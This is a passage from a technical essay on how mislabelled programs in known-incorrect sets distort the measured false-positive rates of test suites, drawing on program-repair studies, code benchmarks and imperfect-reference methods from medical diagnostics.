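|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |

Only 2 of the 135 "incorrect" labels conflict with the majority, compared with 10 of the 43 "correct" ones. If the majority is right, about 1.5% of the patches in a known-incorrect set built from the researchers' labels are actually correct. The set's larger fault is that it omits the incorrect patches that the researchers labelled "correct".

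The majority can also be wrong, and is likely to be when a patch fixes the bug acceptably but isn't equivalent to the developers' patch. Le and colleagues asked about equivalence, so a developer who follows the instructions answers "no", and a correct patch enters the known-incorrect set. The hidden tests of repository tasks cause the same problem when they enforce details of the gold patch, as the SWE-Gym audit found.

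### Can generated tests replace the judges?

Le and colleagues also tried two tools that write tests automatically. DiffTGen looks for inputs on which the repaired program and the developers' version give different results. Randoop calls the program's methods at random and records what the developers' version does. Of the 152 patches that the majority of the developers had judged incorrect, DiffTGen caught 27 and Randoop 31, and together they caught 51. A set that relied on these tests for its labels would leave out two thirds of the incorrect patches.

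Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, got a much more favourable result. They collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The researchers who published the patches had labelled 381 of them overfitting. Ye and colleagues generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' versions, using Randoop and EvoSuite, which searches for tests that cover more of the code. These tests caught 274 of the 381, or 72%.

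Part of the improvement comes from EvoSuite, which caught 248 patches by itself. The tests also detected when a patch raised an error that the developers' version didn't, while DiffTGen compares only values. But the patches were probably also easier to catch. DiffTGen caught 38% of them, twice its share in the earlier study, and Randoop caught 31%. The tests may therefore catch less than 72% of the patches in other sets.

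The other 257 patches had "correct" labels. Of these, 160 had the same code as the developers' patches, so their labels were not in doubt. The researchers had read the remaining 97 and judged them equivalent to the developers' patches, but 16 of them failed a generated test. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that 10 were incorrect. The researchers who had published those 10 patches agreed.

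Two of the 10 patches show why reading isn't enough. The developers had fixed a bug in a text-formatting function by adding one statement inside an `if` block. A repair tool added the same statement one line too early in one patch and two lines too early in the other. On some inputs, both patched versions use up all the available memory. A reader can easily miss this because the right statement is in nearly the right place.

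The other 6 patches were correct, and the tests had wrongly rejected them. One test set a numerical tolerance to a negative number, which makes no sense but is allowed by the code. Another expected 15.104412573075516, and the patch's result differed only in the last digit. In two cases the developers' own version was wrong. In one of them, a repair tool's patch reports an illegal value that the developers' version silently ignores.

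How much contamination such false alarms cause depends on which patches are tested. Among the 97 patches that looked equivalent, 16 failed the tests and 6 of those were correct, so the contamination ε would be 38%. Among all 638 patches, the tests rejected 290, and ε is only about 2% if the published "overfitting" labels are right.

Those labels are sometimes wrong. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a bug in a charting library. One group of researchers had called it correct, another had called it overfitting, and a third couldn't decide. The developers in Le and colleagues' study called it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, the second and third groups agreed that it was correct. DiffTGen appears to have rejected the same patch, so either its test exposed a difference that doesn't matter or the final verdict is wrong.

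Repair patches are also an unusual selection of incorrect programs. They all passed the project's tests, so they contain none of the faults those tests catch. Half of the patches in Le and colleagues' study came from a single tool, Nopol, which repairs only the conditions of `if` statements.

### The sources compared

Patches are the only source for which researchers have measured errors in both directions on the same programs. In the table, "measured" means a study counted such errors, and "reasoning" means the entry follows from how people build the set.

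| Source | Likely contamination | Basis | Likely selection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by a judge | Correct programs that ran into a time limit, a faulty reference or a strict checker | Measured for some of the causes, not overall | Lacks the wrong programs that the judge accepted, which exist for at least 43.4% of 939 problems | Measured |
| Broken by another contestant | Very low, because every program has a counterexample | Reasoning | Lacks programs that nobody broke | Reasoning |
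| | | | Has subtler faults than rejected programs | Measured, but perhaps on different problems |
| Inserted faults, all kept | Equivalent mutants, estimated at 4 to 39% in four libraries | Measured | Lacks mistakes that come from a wrong idea about the task | Reasoning |
| Inserted faults that fail a test | Near zero if the expected outputs are right | Reasoning | Also lacks the faults that the tests miss | Reasoning |
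| Wrong code from a model, unchecked | Valid code, in an unknown share | Reasoning, with indirect evidence | Lacks faults that the model doesn't think of | Reasoning |
| Wrong code from a model, confirmed by an error message | Very low, with 6 of 1,957 pairs rejected on review | Measured, by reviewers who saw the labels | Lacks errors of logic | Reasoning |
| Patches judged by researchers | About 1.5% (2 of 135) | Measured against a majority of developers | Lacks wrong patches that look equivalent, at least 10 of 97 | Measured |
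| | | | Lacks patches that fail the project's tests | Reasoning |

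## How wrong labels raise or lower the measured false-positive rate

Suppose 1,000 programs are labeled incorrect, but 50 of them are correct. The test suite being evaluated passes 38 of the 950 incorrect programs (4%) and 49 of the 50 correct ones (98%). An experimenter who trusts the labels counts 87 passes and reports a false-positive rate of 8.7%, more than twice the true rate.

### Contamination and selection in one formula

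Let φ_W be the pass rate of the truly incorrect programs in the set, and τ_W the pass rate of the truly correct ones that ended up there. (The W stands for "labelled wrong".) A share ε of the set is correct, so the measured rate m is

m = (1 − ε)φ_W + ετ_W.

In the example, this is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 98% = 8.7%.

The rate the experimenter wants is φ, the pass rate of all the incorrect programs of interest, whether or not they are in the set. Subtracting φ from both sides gives the error:

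m − φ = ε(τ_W − φ_W) + (φ_W − φ).

The term ε(τ_W − φ_W) is the error from contamination. Each correct program in the set replaces an incorrect one, and correct programs usually pass far more often than incorrect ones. The term φ_W − φ is the error from selection, which is zero if the incorrect programs in the set pass as often as incorrect programs in general. If that holds in the example, the whole error comes from contamination and equals 0.05 × 94 = 4.7 percentage points.

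Treating every Barbecue mutant as wrong gives a rate of 59% instead of 33%. The 39% of mutants that are equivalent always pass, so the same formula gives 0.61 × 33% + 0.39 × 100% ≈ 59%.

### The noise floor

A better suite passes fewer incorrect programs, but it still passes the correct ones. So as φ_W approaches zero, the measured rate approaches ετ_W rather than zero. The table holds ε at 5% and τ_W at 98%, and assumes no selection.

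| True φ | Measured rate | Correct programs among those counted as false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.9% | 21% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 34% |
| 4% | 8.7% | 56% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 0% | 4.9% | 100% |

A suite with a φ of 1% lets through a quarter as many wrong programs as one with a φ of 4%, but its measured rate is only a third lower. For the best suites, most of the measured rate therefore comes from label noise. A suite can get below 4.9% on this set only by failing some correct programs.

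Wrong labels can give even a flawless grader a high measured false-positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders used in training language models, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that graders had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. If someone used the rejected answers as a known-incorrect set, a flawless grader would accept the correct ones and so have a measured false-positive rate of 38.5%.

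### How wrong labels hide false positives

Contamination lowers the measured rate only if τ_W is smaller than φ_W, meaning that the correct programs in the set pass less often than the incorrect ones. This can happen when the fault that caused the wrong labels is also in the suite, for example when the overflowing reference supplied both the labels and the suite's expected outputs. It can also happen when the labels and the suite share a checker that rejects valid outputs.

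The reduction is small, however. If all 50 correct programs in the opening example fail in this way, the measured rate is 0.95 × 4% = 3.8%, only 0.2 points below the true 4%. With these values of ε and φ_W, contamination can raise the measured rate by up to 4.8 points but lower it by at most 0.2. A fault shared by the oracle and the suite distorts the measured rate mainly through selection, because the incorrect programs that both accept never enter the set.

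Selection can hide most of a suite's false positives even if every label in the set is right. Suppose there are 1,200 incorrect programs and the labelling oracle misses 200 of them.

| | Incorrect programs | Pass the suite | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled incorrect | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Missed by the oracle | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,200 | 160 | 13.3% |

The experimenter sees only the top row and reports 4%, less than a third of the true rate. If u is the share of incorrect programs that the oracle misses and φ_M is their pass rate, the selection term is

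φ_W − φ = u(φ_W − φ_M),

or one sixth of −56 points, which is −9.3 points. An oracle could miss a third of all incorrect programs without biasing the rate, as long as those programs passed the suite no more often than the others. But that is unlikely, because a fault that one set of tests fails to expose is often hard for another set to expose too.

The measured false-positive rate differs most from the true rate when the oracle and the suite miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader that accepts off-by-one answers whenever the expected answer is 10,000 or larger. If this grader supplies the labels, it labels 12,346 correct when the solution is 12,345. An evaluation of a suite that uses the same grader will then miss this false positive.

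The effects of contamination and selection on the measured rate can also cancel. Suppose that, in addition to the 1,000 incorrect programs, the set contains 110 correct programs mislabeled as incorrect, about 10% of the total, and that 108 of these pass. The measured rate is then 148 out of 1,110, or 13.3%, which is exactly the true rate. If a careful reviewer finds and removes the 110 correct programs, the measured rate falls to 4%, so the estimate becomes much less accurate even though every remaining label is right.

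### The same oracle on a different mix of programs

Contamination depends on the programs as well as the oracle. Suppose an oracle catches 95% of incorrect programs and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. The table gives results for this oracle on two groups of 1,000 programs, and then for the suite from the opening example (φ = 4%, τ = 98%) on the programs the oracle rejects.

| | Half are incorrect | A tenth are incorrect |
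|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs labelled incorrect | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| Correct programs labelled incorrect | 10 of 500 | 18 of 900 |
| Contamination ε | 10/485 ≈ 2% | 18/113 ≈ 16% |
| Measured false-positive rate | 5.9% | 19.0% |

In general, if c is the share of correct programs in the group, s the share of incorrect programs that the oracle catches, and r the share of correct programs that it wrongly rejects, then

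ε = rc / (rc + s(1 − c)).

Wrong labels thus make the measured rate depend on the share of correct programs, although φ doesn't. The measured rate more than triples between the two columns, even though the suite and the oracle are the same. A suite will therefore tend to look worse on a strong model's programs than on those from a beginners' class, because a larger share of the strong model's rejected programs are correct.

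A fairly accurate grader could also produce the 38.5% share of mistaken rejections found in the audit of rejected answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, graders based on fixed rules accept 86 to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. If a grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, 38.5% of its rejections are mistaken when a model answers about 86% of the questions correctly. This share keeps rising as the model improves, even if the grader stays the same.

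### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. They evaluate a new diagnostic test (the *index test*) by comparing its results with those of a *reference standard*, such as a biopsy or a blood culture, which is also sometimes wrong. Their terms need careful translation because a positive result in medicine indicates disease.

| Diagnostic testing | Testing programs |
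|---|---|
| Person with the disease | Incorrect program |
| Index test | Suite under evaluation |
| Reference standard | Labelling oracle |
| Positive result | Program fails the suite |
| Sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive | 1 − φ |
| False-negative rate | φ |
| Specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative | τ |
| Prevalence | Share of incorrect programs, 1 − c |

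An overestimate of sensitivity in medicine thus corresponds to an underestimate of φ.

#### Independent and correlated errors

The direction of the error depends on whether the index test and the reference standard tend to be wrong about the same people. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive formulas for both cases. If the two tests' errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, the measured sensitivity is too low by

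(1 − η)(1 − Sp_Z) J / P(Z = 1).

Here η is the prevalence, Sp_Z is the reference's specificity, P(Z = 1) is the share of people the reference labels sick, and J is the index test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. Everything in the formula except J equals ε, the share of healthy people among those the reference labels sick. J is (1 − φ) + τ − 1 = τ − φ. A suite's measured false-positive rate is therefore too high by ε(τ − φ), the contamination term from before.

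If the suite's errors are independent of the oracle's, the measured φ is never too low for any suite that does better than guessing. It is exact only if the oracle never rejects a correct program (perfect specificity). An oracle that misses half of the incorrect programs does not distort the estimate if its misses are unrelated to the suite's.

If the errors are correlated, Subtil and colleagues subtract a further term from the error in φ:

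(ηξ + (1 − η)ζ) / P(Z = 1).

For programs, ξ is the covariance between failing the suite and being labelled incorrect among the truly incorrect programs, and ζ is the same covariance among the truly correct ones. This term covers both cases in which wrong labels lower the measured rate. ξ is positive when the incorrect programs that the oracle misses also tend to pass the suite, as in the example with 1,200 programs. ζ is positive when a shared faulty reference makes the oracle and the suite reject the same correct programs.

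Subtil and colleagues give two reasons to expect positive correlation between tests in medicine. Two tests may rely on the same biology, or both may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Likewise, in software, people may generate two test suites in the same way, or a fault may be so glaring that any tests would expose it.

Correlation can also be negative if the two tests detect different kinds of cases. For example, a labelling oracle with long inputs might find mainly slow programs, while a suite with only short inputs finds mainly wrong answers. Suppose 500 incorrect programs are too slow and 500 print wrong answers. The oracle catches all the slow programs and 200 of the others. The suite passes 400 of the slow programs and one in ten of the others. Its φ is 45%, but its measured rate on the 700 programs in the known-incorrect set is 60%. Selection alone causes this increase,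 since the set has no contamination.

#### A typhoid example

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) shows how large these effects can be. It assumes that a new typhoid test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that 20% of the people tested have the disease. It then calculates what a study would find with two different reference standards. These are blood culture, which misses half of the cases but never gives a false alarm, and a hypothetical test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The last column converts the results into a false-positive rate for programs. The true rate would be 20%.

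| Reference standard | Correlation with the new test | Measured sensitivity | As a measured φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture | none | 80% | 20% |
| Blood culture | 0.4 among the sick | 96% | 4% |
| Hypothetical test | none | 51% | 49% |
| Hypothetical test | 0.4 | 67% | 33% |
| Hypothetical test | 0.7 | 79% | 21% |

Blood culture causes no contamination, so the whole error in its second row comes from selection, which cuts the measured φ to a fifth of its true value. With the hypothetical test, 41% of the people labeled sick are healthy. This contamination more than doubles the measured φ if the test's errors are independent of the new test's. As the correlation between the two tests' errors rises, it offsets the contamination, and at 0.7 the measured φ is almost right.

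The figure in the last row is far more accurate than the 96% from blood culture, even though the hypothetical reference makes many mistakes. The quality of a reference standard therefore doesn't determine the size or direction of the error.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reaches similar conclusions from simulations motivated partly by satellite mapping. Measured sensitivity and specificity were both too low when the reference's errors were independent of the classifier's, and both too high when the errors were strongly correlated. Foody also simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss but shared the mistakes of a reference that was wrong 30% of the time. On a common measure of agreement that gives coin-tossing a 0 and perfect classification a 1, the classifier scored up to 0.65 against that reference.

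Running a suite on correct programs to measure τ reveals a judge that rejects everything, as the invalid tests in CodeContests showed. Mistakes that the suite shares with the labels stay hidden, because they raise the measured τ and lower the measured φ.

#### Checking only some of the cases

If the reference standard in a medical study is invasive or expensive, doctors use it mostly on people whose index test was positive. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, explains that leaving out people who did not get the reference standard makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Researchers call this *partial verification bias*.

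The same thing happens if reviewers confirm faults mainly in programs that failed the suite. Suppose that 80 of 100 incorrect programs fail and 20 pass. Reviewers examine all 80 that fail but only 5 of the 20 that pass. The known-incorrect set then has 85 programs, 5 of which pass, so the measured rate is 5.9% instead of 20%, although again no label is wrong.

Another medical practice, *discrepant analysis*, is to recheck only the people on whom the two tests disagree. An experimenter does something similar by rechecking the programs that are labeled incorrect but pass. In the opening example, this would remove 49 correct programs and leave 38 passes out of 951, which gives the correct rate of 4.0%. In the example where contamination and selection cancel, it would remove 108 programs and wrongly lower the rate from 13.3% to 4.0%, because rechecking the passes can remove contamination but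 not the effect of selection.

Subtil and colleagues cite many critics who find that discrepant analysis exaggerates a test's accuracy in most situations, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate. But when Subtil and colleagues compared it with other methods, they found it the best in some scenarios. The critics have a strong case when nobody knows what the reference missed, as is usual with programs.

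### Suites built from the labels that score them

Using labels to improve a test suite almost guarantees that the suite's errors will be correlated with the labels' errors. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built new tests for CodeContests this way in *CodeContests-O*. A language model, GPT-5, writes commands that generate test inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system runs the tests on programs already labelled correct or incorrect and tells the model which programs labelled correct failed and which labelled incorrect passed. The model then revises the tests. The loop stops when at least 95% of the programs labelled correct pass and at least 90% of those labelled incorrect fail, or after three rounds.

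Cai and colleagues then scored the tests on the whole pool of about 11 million programs, the same pool that had provided the feedback.

| Tests | TPR | TNR | Measured φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 83.8% | 89.4% | 10.7% |
| CodeContests-O before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| after one round | 89.2% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| after two rounds | 89.4% | 90.3% | 9.7% |
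| after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The loop treats every disagreement with the labels as a fault in the tests. Suppose the official judge accepted the closest-to-zero program that starts its best sum at one billion. A command that generates the list 600,000,000 and 700,000,000 exposes the program's fault. Under its instructions, the model should treat this result as a test that "incorrectly" fails a correct solution, and mark the command for replacement. If the model complies, the suite loses a good test, other programs with the same fault may pass, and the measured TPR goes up.

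If a correct program has the label "incorrect", the loop prompts the model for tests that make the program fail. No valid input can do that if the reference, checker and time limit are sound. The model can therefore succeed only with an invalid input or one that triggers a fault in the reference, checker or time limit, and either would turn the labelling mistake into a mistake in the tests.

It is uncertain how much this affected the published numbers, but it can't explain most of the improvement over CodeContests. The measured φ had already fallen to 10.6% before any feedback, partly because Cai and colleagues started from the input generators of CodeContests+. The three rounds of feedback lowered it by only another 1.5 points. Even if the added tests catch only the programs that prompted them, the rate on new programs would still be about 10.6%, unless the loop also discarded good tests.

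The rise in TPR is harder to interpret because TPR would rise whether the loop removed invalid tests, which would be a real improvement, or removed tests that exposed wrongly accepted programs.

Cai and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on these labels. They trained a small model with each set of tests and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark. The model solved 34.6% of the problems after training on CodeContests-O, 29.6% after training on the largest version of CodeContests+, and 27.1% after training on CodeContests. These results support the claim that the new tests are better, but they don't give a value for φ.

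*AetherCode* takes the method to its limit by improving its tests until their verdicts match the label of every collected program. The measured rate is then exactly zero. Since neither term in the formula, (1 − ε)φ_W or ετ_W, can be negative, both must be zero. The suites therefore reject every program in the set, including any that are correct.

The benchmark has at least 9,120 programs labelled incorrect. If one in a thousand were actually correct, that would be about nine programs, and suites that accept correct programs would pass all of them. So either almost no wrong labels remained at the end, or the tests reject the mislabelled programs too. The first, more favourable explanation is plausible, because an expert who can't write a valid test that breaks a program has good reason to doubt its label.

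But even perfect labels would leave φ unknown. With m = 0 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to φ_W = 0, so the selection term is −φ. Any false positives the suites produce would then be on programs that were not collected.

Test-suite makers can avoid part of the problem by holding back some labelled programs and using them only for the final score. This would show whether the tests catch incorrect programs they weren't written to catch. It wouldn't expose a faulty reference that affected both groups' labels, because the held-back programs would have the same kinds of wrong labels as the rest.

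### When rankings survive wrong labels

Someone choosing between two suites may not need the exact value of φ, only which suite's is lower. If suites A and B run on the same known-incorrect set, the difference between their measured rates is

m_A − m_B = (1 − ε)(φ_W,A − φ_W,B) + ε(τ_W,A − τ_W,B).

If both suites pass the same share of the mislabelled correct programs, the last term disappears, and contamination shrinks the gap by the factor 1 − ε without changing which suite ranks better. The order can reverse only if the better suite passes many more of the mislabelled correct programs than the worse one. With an ε of 5%, its lead in τ_W would have to be more than 19 times the difference in φ_W. With an ε of 38.5%, 1.6 times would be enough.

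A difference this large is realistic if one suite and the labels rely on the same faulty reference. The table compares three suites at an ε of 5%.

| Suite | φ_W | τ_W | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with an independent reference | 4% | 98% | 8.7% |
| B, with an independent reference | 8% | 98% | 12.5% |
| C, with the reference that made the labels | 8% | 0% | 7.6% |

A and B are ranked correctly relative to each other. C accepts twice as many incorrect programs as A but ranks first because it repeats every mistake in the labels. C may still accept nearly all correct programs outside this set, so its ordinary true-positive rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

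The same approach helps with suites that reject too many correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined test suites that language models had written for HumanEval+ tasks. The suites rejected 94 to 98% of wrong programs (a φ of 2 to 6%), but they also rejected 58 to 92% of correct ones. About seven in ten suites required incorrect behaviour. When the experimenters discarded every suite that failed a program known to be correct, the rejection rate for correct programs fell to 5% or less, but fewer suites remained.

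Contamination makes such suites look even better. At an ε of 5%, a suite with a φ_W of 4% and a τ_W of 25% has a measured rate of 5.1%. Suite A catches just as many incorrect programs but has a measured rate of 8.7%, so the difference rewards a suite for failing correct programs.

Cai and colleagues' results include a milder case that arises even without wrong labels. The HardTests suites have a measured φ of 10.8%, slightly better than the 11.2% of the middle-sized version of CodeContests+. But they pass only 68% of the programs labelled correct, while CodeContests+ passes 85%. The ratio φ/τ, which determines how strongly a pass indicates correctness, is 0.16 for HardTests and 0.13 for CodeContests+, so CodeContests+ is better by this measure. Cai and colleagues also found that replacing text comparison with checkers raised the TPR in every dataset and slightly lowered the TNR, so ranking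 judges by φ alone would favour those that reject valid outputs.

Selection can reverse the ranking of two test suites even if the labels contain no errors and both suites accept every correct program. Suppose 800 incorrect programs print wrong answers and another 200 print correct answers but run too slowly. Suite A passes 10% of each kind, so its φ is 10%. Suite B has no long inputs and passes 5% of the programs with wrong answers but 90% of the slow ones, so its φ is 22%. If the labelling oracle also lacks long inputs, the known-incorrect set contains only the 800 programs with wrong answers. B's measured rate is then 5% and A's is 10%, so B ranks ahead of A.

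If test suite A contains all of suite B's tests and some more, wrong labels can't reverse their ranking. Every program that passes A also passes B, so A's false-positive rate can't be higher than B's, whether one uses the true labels or the wrong ones. This holds even if the additional tests are invalid, so a drop in the measured rate after someone adds tests is no evidence that the new tests are good.

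The noise floor makes two good suites hard to tell apart. At an ε of 5% and a τ_W of 98%, suites with a φ of 1% and 0.1% have measured rates of 5.9% and 5.0%. Comparing them program by program helps, because the mislabelled programs that both suites pass don't affect the comparison. In a set of 1,000, the first suite would pass about nine more incorrect programs than the second, and a reviewer could examine the programs on which the suites disagree.

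Such a comparison requires both suites to run on the same programs. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, note that medical reviewers often compare tests using accuracy estimates from separate studies, with different patients and different reference standards. They cite a review in which studies that compared two tests directly gave different results from those that didn't, and only 31% of the available studies were direct comparisons. Published false-positive rates for test suites are no easier to compare. If one paper reports 6% and another 19%, the suites may be equally good, as in the earlier example where only the share of incorrect programs changed.

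## Estimating the rate when the labels cannot be trusted

An experimenter who knows how many labels are wrong can sometimes calculate the true false-positive rate from the measured one. With less information, they can often still narrow the true rate to a range.

### Subtracting the contamination

The measured rate m combines φ_W, the pass rate of the incorrect programs in the set, with τ_W, the pass rate of the correct ones. Solving the earlier equation for φ_W gives

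φ_W = (m − ετ_W) / (1 − ε).

In the example with 1,000 programs, ε was 5%, τ_W was 98% and the measured rate was 8.7%. The formula gives (8.7% − 4.9%) / 0.95 = 4.0%, which is the true value.

An experimenter can estimate ε by examining a sample of the set. τ_W is harder to estimate, because the correct programs in the set are those that the labelling oracle wrongly rejected. If the suite shares the oracle's fault and fails all of them, the measured rate is 3.8%, and an experimenter who assumes a τ_W of 98% gets a corrected rate of −1.2%.

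A negative estimated rate means that an input is wrong or that chance has distorted a small sample. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each from data on children's teeth. In one dataset, dentists found deep decay in 21 of 407 teeth by eye, and a laser device missed one of the 21. The correction assumed that dentists wrongly report deep decay in 0.5% of teeth without it, and it put the device's sensitivity at 104%, a false-negative rate of −4%. On that assumption, about two of the 21 teeth had no deep decay, and the device should have cleared 1.7 of them on average. It cleared only one of the 21, and chance easily explains such a small shortfall.

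In the other dataset, dentists found early decay in 92% of 383 teeth, and the correction estimated that 120% of the teeth were decayed. It assumed that dentists detect only 79.6% of decayed teeth, so they should have found decay in about 80% even if every tooth was decayed. Chance can't explain the gap between 80% and 92%, so the assumed accuracy must be wrong for these teeth.

If the oracle's error rates are known, the experimenter can calculate ε without examining a sample. If the oracle rejects a share s of incorrect programs, r of correct programs and L of all programs, the true share of incorrect programs is (L − r)/(s − r).

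*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the correction from this step and works through an example with 110 patients. In the equivalent example for programs, the oracle labels 50 of 110 incorrect, with s = 90% and r = 15%. About 45 programs are therefore truly incorrect and 65 correct. The oracle wrongly rejects 15% of the 65, which is about 10 of the 50 it rejects, so ε is about 20%. The suite passes 12 of the 50 programs labelled incorrect, a measured rate of 24%, and 48 of the 60 labelled correct. Solving for both pass rates together gives a φ of 9% and a τ of 86%.

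Sherwin counts only five misclassified patients, the difference between 50 and 45. This is a net figure, because the set includes about ten correct programs and omits four or five incorrect ones. Using five to calculate ε would give 10%, and a corrected φ of 17% instead of 9%.

Subtracting contamination does not correct for selection. In the example where the oracle missed 200 of 1,200 incorrect programs, ε was zero, so the corrected rate was still 4%, while the true rate was 13.3%. Sherwin's version avoids this problem only by assuming that the suite and the oracle err independently. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction worked well under that assumption and poorly when the errors were correlated.

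### Bounds on the rate

An experimenter who knows ε but not τ_W still knows that τ_W lies between 0 and 1. Putting both extremes into the formula gives

(m − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ φ_W ≤ m / (1 − ε),

where a result below 0 becomes 0 and one above 1 becomes 1. With a measured rate of 8.7% and an ε of 5%, φ_W lies between 3.9% and 9.2%. It is at the lower end if the suite passes every mislabelled program and at the upper end if it fails them all. If the experimenter knows only that ε is at most 10%, the range widens to 0–9.7%. Collecting more programs of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow this range.

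Undetermined labels can be treated in the same way. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1% of the passing patches were confirmed wrong and 37.3% were undetermined, so the wrong share w is between 26.1% and 63.4% if the confirmed labels are correct. The upper end also depends on both models being right about the patches they both called correct. When two researchers checked 15 of those patches, each judged one incorrect. Using only one model's labels would have given a single estimate of w, 38% with Claude's or 59% with GPT's, and hidden most of this uncertainty.

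Calculating φ with and without the undetermined programs doesn't give its full range. Suppose a suite passes 10 of 100 confirmed wrong programs and 20 of 50 undetermined ones. φ is 10% without the undetermined programs and 20% if they all count as wrong. But if only the 30 undetermined programs that fail are wrong, φ is 10/130, or 7.7%, and if only the 20 that pass are wrong, it is 30/120, or 25%.

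Selection can be bounded too. If the oracle misses a share u of all incorrect programs, then

(1 − u)φ_W ≤ φ ≤ (1 − u)φ_W + u.

For the 1,200 incorrect programs, u is one sixth and φ_W is 4%, so φ lies between 3.3% and 20%. Running the suite on the programs labelled correct narrows this range. Suppose there are 4,000 of them, including the 200 that the oracle missed, and 90 fail the suite. Then at least 110 of the 200 passed. Another 40 passed among the programs labelled incorrect, so φ is at least 150/1,200, or 12.5%.

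Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, applies this kind of reasoning to a widely used COVID-19 antigen test. The maker's final study compared it with PCR, a laboratory test, and found a false-negative rate of 15.4%, up from 8.3% in an interim analysis. If PCR gives no false positives but misses 10% of infections, the antigen test's true false-negative rate in the final study was between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure assumes that the antigen test missed every infection that PCR missed. Even the lower figure is above 15.4%, because the antigen test was positive for few of the people who tested negative on PCR. Under these assumptions, both published rates are too low, however the two tests' errors are correlated.

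Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* if the data narrow it to a range but can't determine it exactly. Obradović derives the narrowest possible range when the reference (here, the oracle) makes both kinds of error. In one of his examples, adapted here to 1,000 programs, the oracle catches 90% of incorrect programs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It labels 500 programs incorrect, and the suite passes 50 of them, so the measured rate is 10%. The suite also fails 50 of the 500 programs labelled correct.

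The oracle's error rates imply that 500 programs are truly incorrect, and that the oracle mislabels 50 of these and 50 of the correct ones. The suite also disagrees with the oracle on 100 programs. If these are the same 100 programs that the oracle mislabels, the suite makes no mistakes and φ is zero. If the suite repeats all of the oracle's mistakes, every disagreement is a further mistake by the suite. It then passes the 50 incorrect programs that the oracle missed and 50 that the oracle caught, so φ is 20%. If the suite repeats at least half of the oracle's mistakes of each kind, φ is between 10%, the measured rate, and 20%.

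These bounds fail if the oracle's assumed error rates are wrong. One can instead assume a range of error rates and combine the resulting bounds, but the true rates must lie in that range. Measuring the true rates would require a better oracle whose own error rates are known.

### Comparing oracles without any true labels

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter introduced a method that avoids this regress by comparing several imperfect tests, without requiring the true answer for any case. The method is a *latent-class model*, which treats correctness as a hidden class and infers it from the pattern of verdicts.

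With two tests, the method needs two groups of cases and three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists. For programs, the groups must contain different shares of incorrect programs, each oracle must have the same error rates in both groups, and the oracles' errors must be independent. If a share p of a group is incorrect, the chance that both oracles reject a program is

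p s₁s₂ + (1 − p) r₁r₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of incorrect programs that the oracles catch, and r₁ and r₂ the shares of correct ones that they wrongly reject. Similar formulas give the chances of the other three combinations of verdicts.

Suppose a contest judge and a suite each give verdicts on 1,000 programs by beginners and 1,000 by strong contestants.

| Judge | Suite | Beginners | Contestants |
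|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Fails | 577 | 148 |
| Rejects | Passes | 163 | 112 |
| Accepts | Fails | 73 | 52 |
| Accepts | Passes | 187 | 688 |

With the judge's labels, the measured φ is 22% for the beginners (163/740) and 43% for the contestants (112/260). Each column contains three independent counts, since the fourth follows from the total. The two columns therefore give six counts for six unknowns: the two error rates of each oracle and the share of incorrect programs in each group. Only one solution fits, apart from its mirror image, in which "correct" and "incorrect" swap places. The suite has a φ of 20% and a τ of 95%, the judge rejects 90% of incorrect programs and 10% of correct ones, and 80% of the beginners' programs and 20% of the contestants' are incorrect.

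The method works because only correctness can make the two oracles agree more often than chance within a group. Shared errors break it because they also produce agreement. Suppose the suite still has a φ of 20%, but it passes 60% of the incorrect programs that the judge accepts. The model's estimate of φ is then 15%, and its estimates of the share of incorrect programs in the two groups are 75% and about 19%. This amounts to counting one in sixteen incorrect programs as correct, because the two oracles so often accept the same ones.

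Its predictions still match every count exactly, so the data can't reveal the mistake. Adding a third group doesn't help, because the same one in sixteen would fit that group too. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which compares COVID-19 tests in three groups, includes extra terms for shared errors in its equations. The counts for two tests can't determine such terms, however many groups there are, so their values must come partly from outside knowledge.

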